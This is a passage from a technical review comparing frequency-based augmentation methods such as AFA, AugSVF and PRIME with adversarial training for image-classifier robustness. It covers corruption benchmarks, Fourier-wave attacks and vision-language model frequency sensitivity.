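| Network and other augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
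|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 32.9 → 35.9 (+3.0) | 34.8 → 41.7 (+6.9) | 34.9 → 37.1 (+2.2) |
| ResNet-50, standard | 39.2 → 46.2 (+7.0) | 39.9 → 47.6 (+7.7) | 41.2 → 46.2 (+5.0) |
| CCT, standard | 43.9 → 51.9 (+8.0) | 50.3 → 58.5 (+8.2) | 43.4 → 50.7 (+7.3) |
| ResNet-18, PRIME | 43.6 → 47.2 (+3.6) | 42.0 → 47.3 (+5.3) | 42.4 → 43.8 (+1.4) |
| ResNet-50, PRIME | 49.2 → 53.9 (+4.7) | 46.4 → 54.2 (+7.8) | 47.2 → 50.2 (+3.0) |
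| CCT, PRIME | 54.1 → 58.7 (+4.6) | 54.5 → 61.2 (+6.7) | 50.7 → 54.5 (+3.8) |

AFA improves every score in the table, and the larger networks gain more than the ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy rises from 75.6% to 76.5%.

The comparison also includes APR-SP, which uses both the paired and single-image versions of amplitude exchange. With a ResNet-50, it scored 42.9% on ImageNet-C and 45.9% on ImageNet-C-bar, lower than AFA on both. On ImageNet-3DCC, APR-SP was worse than standard training (39.8% against 41.2%), and its clean accuracy was only 71.9%. Adding AFA to APR-SP raised ImageNet-C accuracy to 47.6%.

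AFA has less room to improve results on small images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, adding AFA raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.0% with AugMix, but only from 89.8% to 90.6% with PRIME. For a CCT trained with PRIME on CIFAR-100, corruption accuracy stayed at 67.9% when AFA was added.

The ResNet-50 results contain a puzzle. Vaish and colleagues give PRIME 49.2% on ImageNet-C, whereas its inventors published 55.0% for the same architecture. The published figure is even higher than the 53.9% for PRIME and AFA together. The training recipes differ a great deal:

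| ResNet-50 model | Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, Modas and colleagues | 100 epochs of fine-tuning, starting from a fully trained network | 77.0 | 55.0 | 49.6 |
| PRIME, Vaish and colleagues | 90 epochs from random weights | 72.1 | 49.2 | 46.4 |
| PRIME and AFA, Vaish and colleagues | 90 epochs from random weights, two copies of each image | 74.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 |

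The published PRIME model was first trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then on distorted ones for longer than the retrained model's entire training run. The retrained model started from scratch and trained only on PRIME's distorted images, for 90 epochs (passes through the training set). Its low clean accuracy suggests that it had not finished learning.

AugMix shows the same pattern, so the training recipe is the likely cause. The AugMix model that Modas and colleagues took from a public collection scored 48.3%, while the one retrained for the AFA study scored 43.4%. Vaish and colleagues also compared their ResNet-50, trained for 90 epochs with both AugMix and AFA, to an AugMix model trained for 180 epochs without AFA. The 180-epoch model did better on most corruptions, which they attribute to its longer training.

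Using one recipe for every method isolates the effect of adding AFA. The result supports the claim that AFA improves a PRIME model trained from scratch for 90 epochs. It does not show that AFA would improve PRIME at its best, because the extra copies may partly make up for training that was too short. Settling this would require adding AFA to the fine-tuning recipe.

AFA roughly doubles the computation in each training step and uses 1.62 times the memory. A fairer baseline would use the same computation for a second copy of each image without added waves, or for more epochs. The closest evidence suggests that extra training would not close the gap with AFA. When Modas and colleagues trained PRIME for 1.5 times as many epochs on the 100-class subset, corruption accuracy rose by 0.9 points, from 71.6% to 72.5%. But that network had already trained for 100 epochs and used the Jensen-Shannon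 loss, so a network trained for 90 epochs without that loss may have gained more from extra training.

The loss function also matters. A ResNet-18 trained with AugMix and AFA scored 36.8% on ImageNet-C with the Jensen-Shannon loss and 41.1% with plain cross-entropy on both copies. This 4.3-point difference is larger than the three points AFA contributes to a standard ResNet-18.

### Resemblance between training and test images

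A network can score well on a corruption because it saw something very similar in training. Modas and colleagues argue that this explains much of PRIME's success. When they blended filtered copies with the original, some of the resulting images looked like the benchmark's frost, fog or contrast changes. Blends of warped copies looked like zoom blur, and blends of colour-mapped copies looked like noise.

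*PRIME: A Few Primitives Can Boost Robustness to Common Corruptions* measures how closely augmented images resemble corrupted ones, using features extracted by a separate network, SimCLRv2. The comparison covers 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with 75 corrupted versions (15 types at five severities), 100 copies augmented with PRIME and 100 with AugMix. For each method, the paper matches every corrupted image to the augmented copy of the same photograph with the smallest cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of features point in the same direction. The average distance to the nearest copy was 0.0077 for PRIME and 0.0175 for AugMix, compared with 0.0254 for the unaltered photograph. Without mixing, the distance rose to 0.0106 for PRIME and 0.0206 for AugMix.

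The two methods rank in the same order by distance and by accuracy, but two results on one benchmark are weak evidence of a cause. ImageNet-C-bar is a better test because Mintun, Kirillov and Xie assembled its corruptions in 2021 to look different from those in ImageNet-C. They found that existing augmentation methods did worse on it. If PRIME's advantage comes largely from its augmentations resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions, that advantage should shrink on ImageNet-C-bar.

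PRIME's lead over AugMix shrinks on corruptions outside ImageNet-C. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, the lead fell from 10.9 points on the original corruptions to 4.0 on the new ones. With the ResNet-50 on full ImageNet, it fell from 6.7 points to 3.1, and PRIME's gain over standard training fell from 15.8 points to 9.6. Roughly half of PRIME's advantage over AugMix therefore seems tied to the particular corruptions in ImageNet-C, while the rest carries over to unfamiliar ones.

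AFA has the opposite problem. Its training images look little like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but two of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves. Single-frequency noise is close to what AFA adds in training, and the concentric waves are similar patterns bent into rings. Vaish and colleagues list both among the corruptions on which AFA helped most. With a ResNet-18, AFA gained 6.9 points on ImageNet-C-bar, more than twice its gain on ImageNet-C and three times its gain on ImageNet-3DCC.

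By a rough calculation, the overlap could explain all of the ResNet-18's extra gain on ImageNet-C-bar. An average gain of 6.9 points over ten corruptions is 69 points in total. If AFA raised accuracy on eight of them by 3.0 points each, its average gain on ImageNet-C, the two wave corruptions would have to supply the remaining 45 points, or 22.5 each. Gains that large are quite possible because standard networks do very poorly on wave corruptions. In tests by Modas and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 scored 19% on single-frequency noise and 14% on concentric waves, and PRIME, which adds no waves directly, raised these scores by 23 and 12 points.

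AFA improves the ResNet-50 and the CCT by 5.0 to 8.0 points on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC. The gains are largest on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. These corruptions look nothing like regular stripes but spread over the same high frequencies, so frequency coverage explains the gains better than visual resemblance does. A network that has learned to ignore fine stripes of every direction and spacing apparently ignores fine random noise as well.

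### The fog-noise experiment

Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% but lowered it from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on contrast changes. Because fog acts mainly on low frequencies, they tested whether adding noise with fog's own spectrum would help. If robustness depended only on which frequencies the training noise covered, noise with the right spectrum would protect a network against any corruption.

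They first measured how much the fog corruption typically changes an image along each Fourier basis wave $U_{i,j}$, and called this size $\sigma_{i,j}$. Then they trained a network on images with the added noise

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Each wave gets an independent random coefficient of the size that fog would typically give it. On average this noise has the same strength as fog at every frequency. The resulting accuracy on real test fog, in per cent, was as follows:

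| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training with the noise lowered the network's accuracy on fog at every severity, by five points in the lightest fog and 28 in the heaviest. Yet the network's Fourier heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency waves, as the training was designed to make it. A network can therefore become more robust to each wave separately while becoming less robust to a corruption made mostly of those waves.

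Yin and colleagues suggest that low and high frequencies are not interchangeable, because a network can learn to ignore weak fine detail far more easily than coarse shading. A simpler reason may also be that matching the average spectrum does not reproduce how the waves line up with one another. In fog they combine into a smooth haze that also reduces the scene's contrast, whereas waves with independent coefficients form random blotches. The network may have learned to cope with these blotches without becoming any more robust to haze.

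Another of their experiments supports the importance of resemblance between training and test corruptions. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption they could reproduce, they trained a network on all the others and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, which is unsurprising because the training set included speckle and impulse noise. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 94% with other blurs in the training set. Accuracy on fog, which has no such similar corruption in the benchmark, barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.6%.

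Training can improve accuracy on fog without imitating fog's spectrum. A network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image edits, scored 95% on both fog and contrast changes, even after Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits. Adding waves to training images therefore seems to prepare a network well for high-frequency damage but unreliably for low-frequency damage. AugSVF's weakness on contrast and the trade-off under Gaussian noise are consistent with this pattern, which also makes AFA's extra low-frequency draws less valuable than they might seem.

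### Newer methods and stronger baselines

*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes when a network is exposed to each frequency during training. It modifies DINOv2, a method for training transformers to learn image features without labels. For the first 75% of training, the network trains only on images shrunk to half their width and height, which removes the fine detail. For the rest, it trains on full-size images with Gaussian noise in a random square patch. After training, a linear classifier uses the learned features.

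On the corrupted version of a 100-class ImageNet subset, training with the frequency schedule and noise patches raised accuracy from 46.8% to 52.9%, with almost no loss on clean images. About 85% of that gain came from the four noise corruptions, where accuracy rose by 21 to 28 points each. Accuracy on the other 15 corruptions rose by only 1.1 points on average. Since the network had trained on noise patches, most of the gain again reflects the resemblance between the training and test corruptions. The frequency schedule without the patches left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 46.6%. It raised accuracy on contrast changes by nearly four points but slightly lowered it on all four kinds of noise.

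Even the gain from noise patches disappeared at larger scale. When Zhang and colleagues used a bigger transformer and the full ImageNet training set, their method had an ImageNet-C error of 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary DINOv2, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. The benefit at this scale was speed, as training required 2.25 times less computation and took about ten days instead of nearly 17.

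*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) modifies the network's first layer rather than the training images. During the first five epochs of training, the method compares the layer's responses to clean images and to copies with altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the half of the filters whose responses change least, replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of those it kept, and then holds the layer fixed. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, or to 46.3% with strong augmentation. AFA alone reached 46.2% from the same starting point, but neither study tested the other's method.

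The new method also transfers poorly to unfamiliar corruptions in some settings. When Yang and colleagues added it to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 72.8 to 68.1, but on ImageNet-C-bar it rose slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4. The method uses contrast changes and noise to choose its filters, and both are ImageNet-C corruptions, so resemblance may again partly explain the difference. With ConvNeXt-base, a larger and more modern convolutional network, the mCE on ImageNet-C-bar improved from 53.1 to 50.1.

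The baselines in the same study may matter more for judging frequency augmentation. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 without any frequency-based method, using a modern recipe of 600 epochs, random image edits, blended and partly erased training images, and softened labels. It reached 80.7% accuracy on clean images and an mCE of 66.5 on ImageNet-C and 66.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. The ResNet-50 with AFA scored 68.0 and 69.4 after 90 epochs. These figures can be compared because both studies report an mCE of 76.7 on ImageNet-C for the standard ResNet-50. A long modern recipe can therefore match what AFA adds to a short, plain one, but it requires far more training. PRIME's published model does clearly better than both, with an mCE of 57.5 on ImageNet-C.

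It is uncertain how much AFA would add to such a recipe. The best indication comes from the CCT, which Vaish and colleagues trained with two of the same ingredients, MixUp and CutMix (which pastes a piece of one training image into another). AFA still lowered the model's mCE on ImageNet-C from 70.7 to 61.0, so it is not redundant with at least those two methods.

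## Results against Fourier attacks

A network can score well on average across many corruptions and still fail almost completely at one frequency, so these defences also need to be tested directly against single-frequency waves. AugSVF does very well in such a test, but it was trained on every frequency used in the attack. The evidence for AFA is mostly visual. There seems to be no published test of either method against optimised universal perturbations.

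### AugSVF under every wave

Soklaski and colleagues added each Fourier basis wave in turn to every test image and measured the error. The mean over all waves is the expected error for a randomly chosen wave, and the maximum is the error when an attacker picks the most harmful wave. The table gives mean / maximum error in per cent.

| Dataset | Norm (peak change) | Standard training | AugMix | AugSVF |
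|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 (11/255) | 24 / 83 | 12 / 38 | 6 / 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 (22/255) | 46 / 88 | 28 / 83 | 9 / 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 (34/255) | 60 / 90 | 42 / 89 | 13 / 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 (45/255) | 68 / 90 | 53 / 90 | 19 / 44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 55 / 92 | 39 / 69 | 27 / 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 74 / 98 | 58 / 95 | 31 / 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 83 / 99 | 70 / 98 | 36 / 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 88 / 99 | 78 / 99 | 43 / 69 |

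On CIFAR-10 at norm 2, the worst wave raises the standard network's error to 88%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. AugMix helps against weaker waves, but its worst-case error at norm 2 is 83%, compared with 15% for AugSVF. AugSVF's worst-case error rises to 44% at norm 4, twice the largest norm used in its training. Soklaski and colleagues consider waves of this strength about as visually disruptive as the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

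The maximum error is more informative than the mean because it bounds the error at every frequency. Most waves on the grid have high frequencies, so a network could have a low mean error and still fail badly on a few low-frequency waves. AugSVF does not fail this way at norm 2, where its maximum error is 15%.

With the training waves, a Fourier attack must be about three to four times as strong to cause a similar error. On CIFAR-10, AugMix has a mean error of 12% at norm 1, while AugSVF reaches 13% only at norm 3. On CIFAR-100, AugMix has a worst-case error of 69% at norm 1, and AugSVF reaches the same figure at norm 4.

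They do less to make it equally robust at all frequencies. At norm 2 and above, the worst wave adds two to three times as much to AugSVF's clean error as the average wave does. On CIFAR-10 at norm 4, the gap between the worst and the average wave is 25 points, so an attacker still gains a lot by choosing the frequency.

The attack also raises the standard network's calibration error on CIFAR-10, which reaches 90% at norm 4. An error that high is possible only if the network is almost certain of nearly every answer and nearly always wrong. Calibration error peaks at 79% for AugMix and 32% for AugSVF.

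Soklaski and colleagues tested waves that were identical in all three colour channels and waves whose sign varied at random between channels. Identical waves tend to cause more errors at high frequencies, while waves with random signs tend to cause more at low and middle frequencies. Earlier studies had used only random signs, which made AugMix look fairly robust. With identical channels, AugMix had an error rate of about 80% on CIFAR-10 for some high-frequency waves of norm 2.

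The attack test did not include a network trained with waves alone, so it is unclear whether the waves would protect a network as well without AugMix's other edits.

### What was new to the network

The test used a phase absent from AugSVF's training. (The paper gives it as 1/8 of a cycle in one place and 3/4 in another, but neither was among the three training phases.) Generalising to a new phase is easy, because changing the phase only slides the stripes sideways, and convolutional networks respond similarly to a pattern wherever it lies. AugMix's shifts also slide the stripes when they follow a wave in the chain, so the network probably saw phases close to the test phase during training.

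Wave strength was a harder test because mixing weakens the training waves, so very few of them were as strong as even the weakest waves in the attack. The network was still robust to much stronger ones.

Training had already included sinusoidal waves at these frequencies, so the test shows generalisation to stronger and shifted versions of those waves, but not to unfamiliar frequencies. This could be tested by leaving a band of frequencies out of training and attacking the network there. If training had reduced a general reliance on a few frequencies, the error in the missing band should fall as well. If the network had become robust only to the waves used in training, it should remain vulnerable in that band, and a linear model might even come to rely on the band more.

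This distinction matters less for practical defence against a Fourier attack. The number of frequencies is finite and training can cover them all, so an attacker who can add only one wave cannot pick a frequency that was left out of training.

### AFA's heat maps

Vaish and colleagues drew Fourier heat maps for ImageNet models trained with PRIME or TrivialAugment, with and without AFA. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen ordinary edit at random strength. A ResNet-18 with standard training was very sensitive at low and middle-high frequencies. Models trained with PRIME or TrivialAugment still had weaknesses at the same frequencies, and adding AFA reduced them, mostly at middle-high frequencies. The maps for the transformer CCT show a similar improvement.

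PRIME's remaining weakness is unsurprising, because its random filter rarely produces a strong, isolated fine wave. AFA helps less at low frequencies, even though it draws each coarse wave more often than each fine one. The most likely reason is the one Yin and colleagues suggested for fog, which is that a network can learn to ignore faint detail more easily than broad shading, because it needs the shading to recognise objects.

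The maps are hard to compare with the AugSVF results because they come without summary numbers. They could be summarised with separate averages for low and high frequencies, as *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* does, counting a frequency as low if its two coordinates add up to at most 8 cycles. Separate averages are useful because the low region contains only 14% of the cells on a 32 by 32 grid, so an overall average mostly reflects the high frequencies.

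The AFA maps also use a milder and more variable perturbation than the original method. Vaish and colleagues multiply each wave by a random number between −1 and 1, whereas Yin and colleagues use either −1 or 1, so the average wave in the AFA maps has only half its nominal strength. Waves that were identical in all colour channels did the most damage to AugMix at high frequencies, but the AFA maps do not test these separately because each channel gets its own random factor.

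AFA's large gains on the two wave corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar partly fill this gap. One corruption adds single-frequency noise that is the same in every channel, unlike AFA's training waves, and the other adds concentric waves, which AFA never uses. AFA's robustness therefore extends at least a little beyond the exact patterns in its training.

They also added AFA's waves to 100 copies of each of three ImageNet photographs and plotted the networks' internal features for these copies in two dimensions. Copies of different photographs were easier to tell apart in the network trained with AFA than in the standard network. This suggests that the waves disturb its features less, but three photographs are a very small sample.

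### Attacks that nobody seems to have tested

A Fourier attack adds one wave, but an attacker could add several. Sixteen different waves of norm 1 have a combined norm of 4. If a linear model relies equally on all sixteen frequencies and the crests line up with its weights, the sixteen waves change its output four times as much as a single wave of norm 4. Good results against single waves therefore give no useful bound on the damage from a combination. AugSVF trains on some combinations, with two or more waves in about 12% of its mixed copies, but the attack test used only one wave at a time.

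Localised patterns are another gap. Stripes confined to a patch a quarter as wide as the image have their energy spread over roughly four neighbouring frequencies along each axis, rather than concentrated at one. A network that has learned to recognise and discount stripes across the whole image might not recognise a small striped patch.

The most important untested case is the optimised universal perturbation, one pattern that an attacker computes in advance to fool a network on most images. On CIFAR-10, such a pattern has 3,072 adjustable pixel values, while a Fourier attack chooses from a few hundred frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato argued that Fourier waves characterise "at least a subset" of universal perturbations, which leaves open how large that subset is.

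AugSVF may help against the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2017. Soklaski and colleagues point out that these perturbations exploit narrow bands of high frequencies, where models trained with AugSVF are much less sensitive. They left testing this to future work, and no later study appears to have done it for AugSVF or AFA. The linear theory suggests that any protection may be limited, because spreading a model's weights over many frequencies protects it from single waves but not from a perturbation that combines those frequencies.

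Soklaski and colleagues also asked whether robustness to waves reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made mostly of those waves. Yin and colleagues' fog-noise experiment had already provided one counterexample.

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) gradually changed one image's Fourier amplitudes or phases into those of another and measured how erratically each model's predictions varied along the way. These measures helped explain why some models built from CLIP do better on altered images than their clean accuracy would predict. But no single measure, Fourier-based or otherwise, consistently explained robustness across models and kinds of image change. The study did not add waves to images, so it is only indirect evidence about heat maps, but it suggests that a good heat map should not replace other tests.

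### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text, are also sensitive to particular frequencies, but studies disagree about which ones matter most.

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) used a method from research on human vision. They showed models noise confined to a narrow band of frequencies, asked whether a pattern was visible, and found the contrast at which half of a model's answers were yes. The most easily detected frequencies differed considerably between the eight main models, and the answers also depended on the wording of the question.

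They then added noise to photographs, at equal strength in each frequency band, and had InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B classify them. Both models lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies they detected best. Removing frequencies instead of adding noise also did the most harm in those bands, though less than the noise did. Because the noise was equally strong in every band, this is good evidence that frequency itself matters, though only for two related models.

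Two studies of Qwen3-VL-2B give conflicting results. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whatever the noise's frequency. Attacks optimised for each image were also about equally successful in the low band (79%) and the high band (82%). The effect of random noise is surprisingly large, given that its strength was at most 16/255 and that rotating the picture changed only 12% of the answers in the same study.

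Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) found much less sensitivity to high frequencies in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*. They applied 78 variants of image changes, such as blur and brightness shifts, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer moved. In three of four runs with Qwen3-VL models, high-frequency changes moved it by 0.20 to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.93 to 1.73 for low and middle frequencies. In the fourth, with the 2B model on computer-generated scenes, high-frequency changes mattered about as much as the others.

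The two studies measured different things, which may explain some of the conflict. The image changes in the second study probably differed in strength as well as frequency, so if an effect was small at high frequencies, that may be partly because those changes were weak.

Bucarelli and colleagues explain their result by noting that only 3% to 5% of the Fourier energy in the model's attention to the image is in the highest frequency band. But on one of their two datasets, attention is spread over a grid of 12 by 16 image patches, which cannot represent a pattern finer than eight cycles across the picture. Low energy in the highest band of that attention is therefore little evidence of how the model handles fine stripes within a patch.

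Faint changes can also affect judgements that depend on fine detail. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, asked Qwen2-VL-7B to rate from 0 to 10 how likely an image was to be a real photograph. High-frequency changes, selected by their effect on the rating, moved the average by 0.1 to 0.7 points across ten sets of images. The share of photographs that the model judged real fell from 89% to 72% for CIFAR-10, but by less than one percentage point for COCO. Selecting the most effective change would shift the average somewhat even if the ratings only varied at random, so the small shifts are weak evidence that the model relies particularly on high frequencies.

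None of these studies trained a model with added waves, so it is unknown whether AFA or AugSVF would help vision-language models. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that another defence, adversarial fine-tuning, gave CLIP first-layer filters that suppress high frequencies. Such filters would do little against low-frequency noise, which also changed many of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers.

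## Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training works against attacks optimised for each image, while amplitude exchange almost completely fails. The other frequency methods seem to be untested against these attacks. Random augmentation usually gives higher accuracy than adversarial training on images with common corruptions and loses less accuracy on clean ones.

### Common corruptions

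Yin and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the mCE. The low-pass model blurs every image before it enters the network.

| Training | Clean | Corruption average | mCE | Shot noise | Glass blur | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96 | 77 | 100 | 68 | 57 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| Gaussian noise | 94 | 83 | 98 | 92 | 80 | 92 | 72 | 57 |
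| Adversarial | 87 | 81 | 108 | 83 | 80 | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| Low-pass filter | 92 | 83 | 89 | 74 | 88 | 90 | 82 | 69 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 86 | 64 | 78 | 76 | 96 | 95 | 95 |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy by four points but worsens the mCE, which depends on relative changes in error. Under glass blur, it cuts the error from 43% to 20%, a ratio of 0.46. Under fog, the error rises from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.73. The 23-point gain therefore lowers the mCE by much less than the 17-point loss raises it. Fog and brightness changes, the latter with a ratio of 2.55, account for the whole deterioration, since the mean ratio over the other 13 corruptions is 0.84.

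The adversarially trained model does worse than the normal model on both brightened and foggy images, but for different reasons. It is about 87% accurate on both clean and brightened images, so brightness changes hardly affect it, and it trails there only because its clean accuracy is lower. Fog lowers its accuracy by 15 points, compared with six for the normal model, so it is more fragile in fog. Contrast changes lower its accuracy by ten points and the normal model's by 14, so its lower clean accuracy explains that gap too.

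The low-pass filter scores higher on average than adversarial training, without any search for harmful perturbations, and both are weak on fog and contrast. Much of the benefit of adversarial training on this benchmark may therefore come from making the network ignore fine detail. AutoAugment scores highest on average and does not share the other two methods' weakness at low frequencies.

### Adversarial training with smaller perturbations

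Several studies concluded that adversarial training does not help with common corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training could strongly reduce robustness to them, especially to fog and contrast changes. Universal adversarial training, which uses a perturbation shared between images, slightly raised overall accuracy on ImageNet-C but severely reduced it on some corruptions.

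Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, replied that such studies had used publicly available robust models without adjusting the size of the training perturbations. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, they found that the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel gave 73.8% accuracy, slightly below the 74.6% of standard training, while a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%. Limiting the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation to 0.1 gave 83.4%. Compared with standard training, this lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.6% and reduced calibration error on corrupted images from 16.6% to 10.5%.

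Tuning the size did not remove the weakness on fog and contrast:

| $\ell_2$ limit in training | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption average | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls with every increase in the perturbation limit. At the best setting, accuracy is 13 points lower than with standard training on contrast but only 1.5 points lower on clean images, so the network has also become more fragile to contrast changes. The best limit is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, so no single setting is best for every corruption.

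On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best adversarial training raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%, while AugMix with its consistency loss reached 59.3% with the same network. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reached 88.6%. Adversarial training is therefore a strong baseline on small images but a weak one on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues chose the perturbation limits using the test corruptions, which could have inflated their results, but choosing them with four other corruptions gave the same final accuracies.

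These small perturbations help even though most corruptions in the benchmark change an image by more than ten times the limit of 0.1. Kireev and colleagues attribute the advantage over random noise to the loss that each method minimises. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise of a fixed strength nearly always has about the same norm, so training with it minimises the average loss at that distance from the image and doesn't guarantee a low loss at smaller distances. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss anywhere within the limit.

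A network trained only on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss near that strength and a higher loss on cleaner images. It scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding noise to only half of the training images, at the best strength for that scheme, gave 85.0%, more than adversarial training, although Gaussian noise is itself one of the test corruptions. AugSVF and AFA both vary the strength of their waves and keep clean images in the loss, so they should largely avoid the higher loss on cleaner images. This problem may partly explain why AFA did worse in the ablation that left out the clean images.

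Bishop showed that weak noise added during training acts as a penalty on the slope of the network's output. Kireev and colleagues also tested this view by penalising the slope directly, which gave only 78.3%. The gains from noise and adversarial training must therefore depend partly on how the network behaves further from the training images.

### Fourier waves

Yin and colleagues' heat maps show the same trade-off directly. With waves of norm 4 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was far more robust than the normally trained one at high frequencies, but less robust at the lowest. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. In another test, they added random noise of norm 8 confined to waves with at most one cycle along each axis. The normally trained network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

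Yin and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on low frequencies, and the perturbations that fool each network support their explanation. Those that fooled the normal network had their energy spread about evenly over the spectrum, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network had it concentrated at low frequencies, much as natural images do.

Adversarial training prepares a network for weak waves at every frequency. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the search covers every wave with a peak of up to 8/255, or a norm of up to 0.71 per channel on a CIFAR-10 image. A network's accuracy under the worst perturbation within the limit is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy under any of these waves, or any combination of waves that stays within the limit.

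Waves of norm 4 have a peak of 45/255, more than five times the perturbation limit used in adversarial training, so an adversarially trained model's robustness to them depends on generalisation. AugSVF trains on waves directly, and its error under the worst norm-4 wave was 44%. Yin and colleagues published their maps without summary numbers, and no study seems to have compared AugSVF and adversarial training on the same test.

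### Attacks optimised for each image

The standard test is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves the perturbation back within the limit if a step takes it outside. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. AutoAttack, a set of attacks, is a more reliable test than either.

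*Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* has the clearest results for a frequency augmentation without adversarial training. It tests APR-SP, the combined form of amplitude exchange, against 20 steps of PGD. These are its results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent and the five severities of corruption averaged:

| Training images | Clean | PGD, 8/255 per pixel | PGD, $\ell_2$ norm 0.5 | Corruptions |
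|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 85.4 |
| Amplitude exchange | 94.3 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 89.1 |
| Clean and adversarial | 83.8 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 81.7 |
| Clean and adversarial amplitude | 88.5 | 42.6 | 52.7 | 85.2 |
| Clean and adversarial phase | 86.2 | 39.6 | 51.6 | 83.6 |

A Wide ResNet trained with amplitude exchange has the highest accuracy on corrupted images but almost zero accuracy under the per-pixel attack. A ResNet-18 and a DenseNet do similarly under this attack, scoring 0.3% and 0.0%. Testing only with FGSM, a weaker attack, would have hidden this failure, because the Wide ResNet still scored 64.5% with the same perturbation limit.

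There seem to be no published accuracies under PGD or AutoAttack for models trained with AugMix, PRIME or AFA without adversarial training. Vaish and colleagues call AFA's images adversarial because the images look unnatural and scatter the network's internal features much as PGD's images do. But AFA never searches for a harmful wave, and they used PGD only for this comparison of features.

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports the nearest result for AugMix. Its attack tries ten random spatial changes on each CIFAR-10 image and keeps the most harmful. A normally trained network was 30% accurate under this attack, compared with 54% for one trained with AugMix. But AugMix already trains on rotations, shifts and shears, and ten random changes are far easier to withstand than a gradient search over 3,072 pixel values.

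Optimised perturbations have a much larger effect than random ones, even in a simple linear model. Suppose a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights of equal size and gives the correct class a score of 1, where a score below 0 is an error. If every pixel value rises or falls by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times the effect of one pixel value. An attacker who chooses each direction to lower the score changes it by 3,072 times the effect of one pixel value. If random changes typically move the score by 0.1, optimised changes of the same size lower it by about 5.5, far more than the drop of 1 needed to cause an error.

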